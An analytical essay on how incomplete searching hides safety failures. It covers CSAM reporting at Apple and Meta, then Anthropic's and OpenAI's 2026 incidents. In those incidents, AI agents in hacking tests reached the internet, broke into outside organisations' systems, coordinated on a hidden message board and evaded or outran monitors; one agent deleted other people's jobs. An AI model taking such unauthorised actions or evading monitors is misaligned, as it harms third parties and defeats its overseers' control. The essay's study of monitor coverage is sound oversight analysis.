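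Platforms that do search mostly use hash matching. A program reduces each image to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that analysts have confirmed as abuse. Microsoft gives its matching tool, PhotoDNA, to qualified organisations for free. NCMEC shares a list of more than 12.1 million hashes, and according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies have chosen to use it. Of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report, just over 300 sent any reports in 2025, and five of them sent over 75% of the total.

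A company that searches for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) must file reports and pay staff to check them, while one that doesn't search avoids both and still complies with the reporting law. Companies' policies therefore differ widely. OpenAI, for instance, scans images for suspected CSAM even for customers with zero data retention.

### The counts for 2023

| Company or service | Reports to NCMEC in 2023 |
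|---|---|
| Facebook | 17,838,422 |
| Instagram | 11,430,007 |
| Google | 1,470,958 |
| WhatsApp | 1,389,618 |
| OpenAI | 329 |
| Apple | 267 |

Meta's three main services sent about 115,000 reports for every one from Apple. In July 2024 the British charity NSPCC compared Apple's count with police records obtained through freedom of information requests. The Guardian, which first reported the comparison, put the police figure at 337 child abuse image offences involving Apple services in England and Wales between April 2022 and March 2023. That was more than the number of reports Apple made worldwide in 2023.

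9to5Mac, a news site about Apple, objected that the charity had partly misunderstood end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Apple cannot report an iMessage that it cannot see. Engadget pointed out that WhatsApp also uses end-to-end encryption and still made nearly 1.4 million reports. WhatsApp can check unencrypted material, such as profile photos, and messages that users report. The objection is also weaker for photos in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, because Apple holds the encryption keys unless customers turn on stronger protection.

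The police comparison shows that 267 was far below the total, but not what share of cases Apple misses. Police may find images on a seized phone and record that the suspect used iCloud, which is different from a platform detecting an upload. Apple searches some of its services, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, credits it with taking hash lists from more sources than before.

### Apple's abandoned scanning plan

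In August 2021 Apple announced a way to search customers' photos for known CSAM without its staff looking through them. Software called NeuralHash would compute a hash of each photo on the customer's phone before the photo went to iCloud. The phone would then compare the hash with a list of hashes of known CSAM, using a cryptographic method that hid the result of any single comparison from both the phone and Apple. Apple could decrypt the matching photos only after an account passed a set number of matches. Its staff would then check them and report any CSAM to NCMEC.

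Privacy advocates objected, and by December 2022 Apple had dropped the plan. heise online's *Reporting of abuse images* reports that Apple was concerned that scanning could break encryption or have other harmful effects. *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years* (Maruf, 2026) reports that the company decided to focus on Communication Safety, a feature that warns children and blurs the image when they receive or try to send nudity. The feature works on the device and files no reports, so NCMEC's tables will not reflect any success it has.

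West Virginia's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that Apple dropped the plan in order to protect its brand and market share. A heading in the complaint attributes the decision to pressure from privacy advocates. Both explanations could be true, since a company that markets its phones as private would lose customers by ignoring such critics.

### Meta's reports after default encryption

Meta began to encrypt Facebook Messenger end to end by default in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024. Reports to the CyberTipline from all sources fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. But in March 2024 Meta also began bundling reports. One bundled report can cover thousands of people who share the same viral image, though it still lists every user and incident. No other company bundled its reports.

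Yiota Souras, NCMEC's chief legal officer, separated the two changes in her testimony to Congress (Souras, 2025, *Testimony of Yiota Souras*). She counted 29.2 million incidents for 2024, including those inside the bundles. Bundling therefore accounts for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop, and platforms reported about 7 million fewer incidents than the year before. After adjusting for bundling, Facebook alone reported about 6.9 million fewer, and Souras called its encryption "the most probable factor". She estimated that Meta's decision to stop reporting a handful of images that broke its own rules but not the law accounted for at most 200,000 reports. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each reported at least 20% less, and she could not explain why.

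Meta (2026) wrote in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that grouping viral content "contributed significantly" to the drop. That is true of the raw total, but NCMEC's adjustment already accounts for grouping, and the passage does not mention encryption.

A better objection to attributing the full 6.9 million to encryption is that Facebook's count was already falling. Comparitech's *The rising tide of child abuse on social media* shows that it fell from nearly 21.2 million in 2022 to 17.8 million in 2023, almost entirely before default encryption began. If it had fallen by the same 16% again, about 2.8 million of the missing reports would have disappeared anyway, leaving roughly 4 million. This crude projection from two years of data suggests that encryption had a large effect of unknown size.

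The half-yearly data do not show whether encryption reduced the number of reports. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* reports that referrals about CSAM fell by about 24% from the first half of 2024 to the second, which fits the timing of encryption. But bundling covered only part of the first half, so it may also explain part of the fall. Referrals rose in 88 countries and territories and fell in 91, and NCMEC offered no definitive explanation.

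A legal change in Europe provides a cleaner test. In December 2020, EU law began to bar platforms from voluntarily scanning for CSAM. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% before lawmakers passed a temporary exemption. Abuse itself is very unlikely to have more than halved when the ban began. One company's motives can't explain the fall either, because the law changed for every platform at once. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, so European counts will probably fall again.

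Report counts can also rise because a company searches more. When Meta expanded its scanning of Instagram in mid-2025, police and NCMEC received a burst of duplicate reports. That year, after checking AI training data, Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports, about one in twenty of all those NCMEC received. Amazon's reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims.

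### The argument over scanning

End-to-end encryption protects messages from thieves, hostile governments and the company that carries them. Opponents of scanning worry most that whoever controls the hash list, the set of codes that images are matched against, could add a protest leaflet. The matching program compares only codes, not what the images depict, and users would have no way to check the list. British officials have already asked for more than child protection requires. According to the NZ Herald, they demanded access to Apple customers' encrypted data to fight child abuse, terrorism and other crimes. Apple contested the demand and withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers. The demand concerned stored data, not a hash list, so it supports the worry only indirectly.

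A legal duty to scan might also help offenders in court. The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution restricts searches by the government, not searches that a private company chooses to make. If a state forces a company to search, a defendant can argue that the company searched on the government's behalf without a warrant, and ask the court to exclude the evidence. Legal Newsline's *Apple wants W.Va. child sex abuse case in federal court* reports that Apple relies on the amendment in its defence against West Virginia.

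NCMEC supports encryption but wants companies to add protections for children before making it the default. Souras told Congress that a platform which "voluntarily chooses to blind itself" may lose both a report and a chance to protect a child. Privacy can also be convenient for the company, which avoids the cost of review and the duty to report, and can truthfully say that it did not know.

The arguments against scanning are strongest for private messages and for scanning software on the customer's own phone. They are weaker for photos on a company's servers when the company holds the encryption keys, because it can match those photos without breaking any encryption. The list of images to match could still be widened to cover other material, but other platforms have accepted that risk.

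### The lawsuits

Victims of childhood sexual abuse sued Apple in California in 2024 on behalf of 2,680 people, seeking up to $32.8 billion. They argued that Apple knew about child sexual abuse material on iCloud and failed to use available technology to find it. In July 2026 Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case under Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The American Bazaar's *Court dismisses lawsuit against Apple* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cannot refile but may appeal, and that the judge said lawmakers had to fix the problem.

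West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026 under state law, alleging a defective product, negligence, public nuisance and breaches of consumer protection law. Apple moved the case to federal court, arguing that it acted under a federal officer when it reported to NCMEC. The federal court disagreed and sent the case back to state court. Legal Newsline's *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court* reports that Apple has filed a notice of appeal.

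The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General v. Apple, Inc* (2026) opens by alleging that Apple has described itself as the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". This overstates the evidence. The words come from a text message that Eric Friedman, who ran Apple's anti-fraud work, sent to a colleague, which became public in 2021 through Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple. In the exchange The Verge published, Friedman contrasted Apple's emphasis on privacy with Facebook's emphasis on safety. When his colleague asked whether there was really a lot of this material, Friedman said yes, but added that Apple had chosen not to know in enough places that it could not really say.

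New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of, among other things, shutting down accounts his office was using to investigate abuse. Meta called the state's arguments sensationalist and irrelevant. In 2026 a court ordered the company to pay $375 million. The American Bazaar groups this ruling with others that avoided Section 230 by holding companies responsible for the design of their products rather than for their users' posts. Court filings described by IBTimes UK show that Meta's staff had estimated which reports the company would lose through encryption, including some about threatened school shootings.

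### Principle or pretext

NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures show only the level of reporting, not how common a crime is. Meta's letter to Grassley likewise says that its high counts reflect its investment in detection and do not mean that the problem is worse on its apps. By the same reasoning, Apple's 267 reports do not mean that the problem is smaller on iCloud.

Friedman's message comes closest to direct evidence of strategic ignorance at either company. He was a manager responsible for fraud, and he believed that abuse material was on Apple's platform and that the company had chosen not to find out how much. But he was one employee writing informally, and he attributed the problem to Apple's priorities, not to a wish to keep its report count low. In August 2021, after he wrote, Apple announced a system that would have produced a great many reports, which would have been an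 odd move for a company determined not to know.

Apple's reasons for giving up the system are harder to judge. The usual test, whether a company sticks to its privacy principle when that costs money, doesn't help much because privacy sells iPhones. In its dispute with Britain, Apple withdrew a feature from a large market when it could have quietly built the access officials wanted, which counts somewhat in its favour. The default settings of iCloud count against it, because they let Apple decrypt most customers' photos. Encryption therefore doesn't explain why Apple won't check those photos on its servers against a list of known abuse images, although fear that the list would be widened might.

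The filings against Meta show that it knew encryption would reduce its reports, but not that it encrypted Messenger for that reason. In 2025 it scanned more of Instagram and sent NCMEC more reports, which a company trying to avoid knowledge would not do. Meta also gains little publicly from a lower count. NCMEC complained, in a statement quoted by The Record, that big technology firms "regularly tout" how many reports they submit. The more likely benefits of encryption to Meta are a more private product and fewer messages to review.

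Apple's internal records from 2021 and 2022 would be much better evidence of why it cancelled the system than anything now public. Its engineers presumably estimated how many accounts the system would flag. Apple's privacy explanation would look like a pretext if the managers who cancelled the system discussed that estimate and what it would mean for headlines or reviewers' workload, but sincere if they discussed governments adding images to the list. West Virginia's lawyers can ask for those records if their case goes ahead, and will need them because a judge applying the doctrine of wilful blindness would want proof that Apple deliberately avoided knowing.

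## What Anthropic found when it searched its own records

Apple and Meta could cite their users' privacy as a reason for not searching more. Anthropic had no such reason in the summer of 2026, when it went back through records of its own model tests and of paid contractors' conversations with Claude, because neither set came from customers. It searched the test records more than once, more widely each time, and published the size of the main searches. Its figures show how the number of known incidents, all of which had already happened, changed as it searched more.

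### The search of 141,006 test runs

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from another machine, usually in an environment with no internet connection. Anthropic switches off the classifiers that would normally block cyber misuse, to measure what the model can do without them. Outside partners build some of the environments.

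On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. Environments that should have been sealed were open, and Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incident was in April.

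No customer took part in these tests, which ran on infrastructure with no access to customer data. A monthly count of customer misuse would not have included the incidents, even if it covered all customer traffic. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how closely the company was watching its own tests, though not of how often customers misuse Claude.

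Anthropic found worrying transcripts on 23 July, the day it began searching its records, and stopped all its cyber tests. It had identified the three incidents by the next day. The April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, even though its transcript was on file. Anthropic accepted that it and Irregular, the partner that supplied the environments, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

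According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's monitoring had concentrated until then on the AI agents its own staff used for coding. Anthropic admits that this monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run in third parties' environments. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward.

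### The fourth incident

For its July search, Anthropic first had to work out which tests might have had internet access. Because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for relevant records and may not check every one. On 9 September Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff had found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

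The July search seems to have missed the January run because of a gap in coverage. The run was not on the list, and nothing suggests that a monitor examined it and judged it harmless. A reader in July could easily have taken 141,006 for the total number of tests with possible internet access, when it was only the number the search had found.

In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not said which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later. Its post of 31 August had mentioned only three, although staff had found the missing transcripts at some point in August. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, and the time this took could explain a short delay.

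After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, many tests unrelated to hacking, and records from training. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

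| Search | What Anthropic examined | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| Routine review before 23 July | A sample of test transcripts | None of the four |
| July search | 141,006 test runs | Three |
| August check | The transcripts that the July search had missed | One more, from January |
| Wide scan, reported in September | About 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of them in detail | The same four |

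Anthropic says it had found all four incidents before its wide scan began, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as necessary to find them. After searching 141,006 runs, Anthropic found a new incident by checking the few it had overlooked. It found none by adding hundreds of millions of other transcripts, so where it searched mattered more than how many transcripts it searched.

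Three of the four incidents consisted of a single run, and the other consisted of four. Anthropic's August post does not give the size of the sample it previously reviewed. If it had drawn a random 10% of test transcripts, there would have been a 48% chance that the sample contained none of the seven runs. With a 1% sample, the chance would have been 93%. The chance of missing all seven would have been higher if the reviewing software sometimes failed to recognise an incident it examined.

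Dividing the number of incidents by the number of transcripts examined corrects the count when a developer samples at random, but it doesn't help here. The July search found six offending runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After the wide scan, the total was seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell almost 3,000-fold while the number of known incidents rose, because most of the added transcripts came from settings where such an incident was very unlikely.

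A more useful figure would be the rate among runs in which a model had internet access and a reason to use it. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test in late July with internet access deliberately switched on. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the security blog rud.is, ten of 122 runs (about 8%) led to unauthorised action against real targets, most of it by Claude Mythos 5. The test was a single challenge, though, and included models from OpenAI.

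### How much the wide scan can rule out

The scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that damaged Anthropic's own systems without going online. Its result also covers only incidents as severe as the four. A separate review of recent internal tests had found milder cases, in which models made use of several badly configured environments without compromising anything outside.

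The scan found all four known incidents again, but this was an easy test of its sensitivity. A scan that caught only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, and this scan's designers already knew what the four looked like. A safety case would need a proper bound on how many incidents the scan could have missed.

Anthropic also tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the July incidents. The new monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. But the new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor therefore judged that no real harm was taking place. The wide scan did detect this incident. Still, even with complete coverage, a monitor that relies on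 what the model writes could leave the worst cases out of the count.

The longer search also changed how Anthropic interpreted the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, and was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real. In September it withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, which it had based on what they wrote. Staff had by then re-run the newest model from several points in its transcript, and in most of these runs it continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the model's decision to stop may have been luck. Its one-week review had therefore counted too few incidents and judged the three it found too leniently.

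### METR's reviews

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial term of eight weeks, which the two can extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. This access lets METR check whether anyone noticed odd behaviour before July, which the transcripts of the four incidents alone would not show. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November, when The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described the investigation as separate from the METR report it was covering.

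METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic, and they differ in how much the reviewers could see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review of this type can find a weak argument but is unlikely to find an incident or a channel that the company overlooked, because the reviewers see only what the company wrote down.

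METR also had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still redact the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This disagreement is unrelated to the hacking incidents, and better access may not have caused it. It does show that an outside reviewer with the company's own data declined to endorse all of the company's assessment.

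Anthropic found the January incident before METR's investigation began, and only because it had to collect records for METR to read. This is the most useful result of METR's involvement so far.

### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic also hires outside firms whose workers talk to Claude and rate its answers, and it uses the results to improve the models. This contractor channel is separate from the apps and API that customers use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's account from its August Risk Report, a periodic assessment of whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe.

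In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. Those classifiers did not run on the contractor platforms until April 2026, because a setting meant for internal use had switched them off. The setting had also switched off the record of flags, so the system neither blocked suspicious requests nor recorded them as suspicious. About 50,000 people had access over the eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges. The contractors' employers had vetted them, but according to the report many of these firms could not have screened out even the less capable of the threat actors that concern Anthropic.

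This channel would have looked perfect to anyone counting flags, because the count was zero and would have stayed at zero whatever the contractors asked. A channel is instrumented if it produces the records that monitoring needs. This one produced half of them, transcripts but no flags, so Anthropic was able to review the transcripts later.

Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same platforms. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get a model to misbehave. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found nothing clearly concerning, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to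 have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. The report concedes that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the contracting firms before April 2026, and The Next Web adds that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person could have asked dangerous questions as part of the job, and a reviewer would have had trouble telling them from a conscientious colleague. Staff read 30 of roughly 378 such transcripts. If ten of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have been a modest job for a company of Anthropic's size.

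Anthropic could do even this check only because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it would have had only about one of the eleven months left to examine at the time of the April discovery. It could then have truthfully reported that it had reviewed all the data it held and found nothing clearly concerning.

### What the February report had covered

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was open, rated the risk that its models would help people make known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It supported this rating by listing safeguards on the stronger models, including real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. On the contractor platforms the classifiers were off, so tens of thousands of people were in effect exempt without vetting by Anthropic.

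In August the company admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it revised the February rating from very low to low. It added that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

This is the clearest example in the episode of an omitted channel producing a reassuring result. The February argument was reasonable for the app and the API, where the safeguards presumably worked as described, but its conclusion covered everything Anthropic did, including a channel that nobody had thought to check. In safety-case terms, a supporting claim was false for one part of the traffic, and that part had no indicator that could have crossed a threshold.

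### Monitoring rates inside the company

The August report also gives the share of each type of internal traffic that Anthropic's automated monitors examine. The monitors examine all traffic from some uses of AI agents and very little from others. According to rud.is, the hacking incidents all fell within a category that is sampled lightly. That would be consistent with Anthropic's admission that it reviewed only a sample of evaluations, but Anthropic did not give a category or rate in that admission.

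These figures let outsiders judge how much evidence an absence of internal incidents provides, which is impossible with most developers. But coverage is only part of the answer, because after the monitors flag something, further software removes false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that this software reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discards most of the genuine alarms. Researchers who read only the remaining cases would see fewer problems than the monitors had found.

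The August report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. The incident was discovered because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no record to check. The company has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but it still does not monitor every employee or every use of AI systems.

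Anthropic published rates, but according to rud.is it left specific weaknesses out of the public report to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. This is a sensible reason, since a model that knew where monitoring was thin could exploit it, but outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. A METR employee spent three weeks early in the year trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew of. thezvi notes that this is not much comfort, because it means the known ones were worse.

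### Oversight or a convenient blind spot

A charge of strategic ignorance requires that the company had a feasible way to search its records, and Anthropic clearly had one. It found the three July incidents in a day, and it re-examined eleven months of contractor conversations with a model it already had.

The charge of strategic ignorance also requires that somebody suspected a problem, and nothing public shows that anyone did. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the test environments were open to the internet. Casar asked whether anyone at either company had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. He wrote that Anthropic's reply of 24 August did not address the question. The charge would be much stronger if an engineer had raised a warning in May or June and been ignored, and METR's interviews with employees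 are the most likely way to find out.

Anthropic's conduct afterwards suggests it did not want to remain ignorant. The organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions, so it could probably have kept quiet. Nobody outside the company seems to have known about the contractor gap, and reporting it forced Anthropic to correct a published safety rating. OpenAI had made a similar admission just before the July disclosure, and a later leak would have looked much worse, so that disclosure is slightly weaker evidence than the contractor one, which had no such prompt.

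The other reading has less to do with motive than with the limits of Anthropic's monitoring. As far as the company's accounts show, routine monitoring found none of these problems. A rival's disclosure prompted the July search, and the request from METR turned up the fourth incident. An outside tip revealed that a few contractors had used a flaw in a data platform to reach models outside their assigned work, including one of the most capable. Deleted jobs exposed the unmonitored agents. thezvi, who gives Anthropic considerable credit for publishing all this, asks whether the company can be sure it would notice a misbehaving model, since it did not notice these incidents until it went looking. On the evidence so far, it would sometimes fail to notice one.

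The same thing has happened in training. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish a model for its written reasoning, since that could teach the model to disguise it. According to the August report, as quoted by thezvi, the company had believed it had removed almost all the errors that exposed this reasoning to the training process, but found more when it looked again. The known share of affected training episodes reached about 5% for one model. thezvi rightly treats these figures as lower bounds, since the search keeps finding more errors.

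An oversight is therefore the better explanation of why nobody looked. Anthropic built monitoring where it expected trouble, but it misjudged tests and contractors. The February rating was still less reliable than it appeared, because it covered a channel with no working safeguard and no count of flags. Readers who relied on it were misled, even if nobody intended that.

The August report leaves out at least one incident entirely, which also limits what full disclosure would settle. Anthropic had asked Claude to review a draft and given it access to internal messages and documents. The Next Web reports that Claude judged the redacted incident to be among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models behave, and argued that the company could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A trust that oversees the company can demand an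 outside review of these reports, but had not done so for this one.

Counts of admitted safeguard failures are most misleading when used to compare companies. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything similar about its own safeguards. Ranking developers by these counts would put Anthropic near the bottom, partly because it searched hundreds of millions of records and published the results. A developer that reviewed a sample, found nothing and stopped there would rank higher.

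## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents before the Hugging Face intrusion

Anthropic missed its incidents because it had not examined the records that contained them. At OpenAI, by contrast, some staff had seen warning signs weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI had announced that it monitored almost everything one group of its agents did.

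### Coverage of the coding agents

OpenAI's employees use AI agents that write and run code inside the company. In 2026 OpenAI described how it checks these agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their users want. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among OpenAI's most capable models, read whole sessions, including what the agent saw, the commands it ran and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Human reviewers received the more serious cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

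The monitor found agents that encoded commands to evade monitoring, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet and tried to slip hidden instructions to users. OpenAI interpreted this behavior as its models being too eager to finish the task. It had not detected any real sabotage or scheming.

As evidence of the monitor's sensitivity, OpenAI cited that it had flagged everything employees reported independently, plus further cases. This is a fairly easy test to pass, as it was when Anthropic's wide scan found its four known incidents again. Employees report only what they notice, and they will rarely notice an agent that hides its actions well.

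The bigger limitation is that the 99.9% figure applied to only one channel and did not cover the agents OpenAI runs in training and in tests.

### Warnings from May to July

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks, some of them probably impossible. OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and on a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives most of the dates below.

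| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet and left one another messages on an internal server | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the server and probed the internal network | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
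| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the server | Responders found the compromise, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back online and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the tests |
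| 20 July | | OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face and told the company |

The May sighting came about 46 days before the break-in, and the June alert 14 days before. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May. Strictly, one team knew, and OpenAI has not said whom that team told. The headline also goes further than OpenAI's technical report, which said some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), changed "could" to "should".

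On 19 July, staff stopped the tests more than five hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, although no published account describes one trying.

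The discovery on 20 July was partly luck. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation, so the two companies realised they might be looking at the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

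### What the monitors covered

OpenAI's conventional security tools monitored its networks and accounts, and they raised the alerts in June and July. The company also had chain-of-thought monitors, but it did not run them on the tests involved in the incident. Before July, these monitors covered many of its largest training runs and, according to OpenAI, "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. That phrase is vaguer than the 99.9% figure. OpenAI may have been measuring something different or may have chosen a cautious phrase, but outsiders cannot reconcile the two descriptions.

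OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests, for the same good reason as Anthropic in its own tests. That reason does not apply to the chain-of-thought monitors, because a monitor that only reads transcripts and alerts a person would not have changed the test results. OpenAI's explanation is that its monitoring had historically focused on coding agents rather than research work.

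Monitoring even a small share of the tests would probably have been enough to reveal what the agents were doing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's invitation. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. More than 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. A random 1% sample of transcripts would have had about a 40% chance of including at least one of those 50, and a chance of over 99.9% of including at least one of the 700. A person or a program would still have had to recognise the behaviour, but the agents discussed it openly in their reasoning.

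OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors' ability to spot exactly the behaviour seen in this incident while reviewing old records, and monitors usually do well on the cases used to improve them. Even if the estimate is right, OpenAI's staff had already received warnings much earlier, 46 and 14 days before the break-in. More monitoring would have helped, but acting on either warning might have helped more.

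OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The rule doesn't cover less capable models, but the company's longer-term goal is to monitor all work in which a model can use tools.

### Why the warnings went no further

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym test and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. On-call staff then advised that the test could continue. The technical report does not give their reasons. One likely reason is that an alert about hacking is less alarming during a hacking test, where agents are supposed to attack something. To see that this case was different, the on-call staff would have needed to know that agents had reached the internet a month earlier, and nothing published shows that they knew.

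The same information was lost again after the server crashed a week later. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of the response did not realise that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a break-in to a server, so they revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known holes and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Those steps would have been sensible against an outside attacker, but the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

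OpenAI's planned reforms suggest what was missing. The company is writing clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. It also says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which would help explain why behaviour seen by one team did not become a concern for another.

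The undated blog post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends that companies at least log all internal use of their most capable models, analyse the logs and follow up anything worrying. OpenAI's logging was fairly good, since the company kept enough records to review millions of past runs afterwards. But it did not analyse the test transcripts as they came in, and it followed up badly on what its staff and security tools found. A coverage figure would show the gap in analysis but not the poor follow-up.

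### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, between the May sighting and the June alert, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the government said the site held only aggregated data. Three other government websites may also have been affected.

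OpenAI discovered its AI's unauthorised access to the Australian government's medical statistics portal while reviewing older training and test records after the Hugging Face attack. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 30 days after discovering it.

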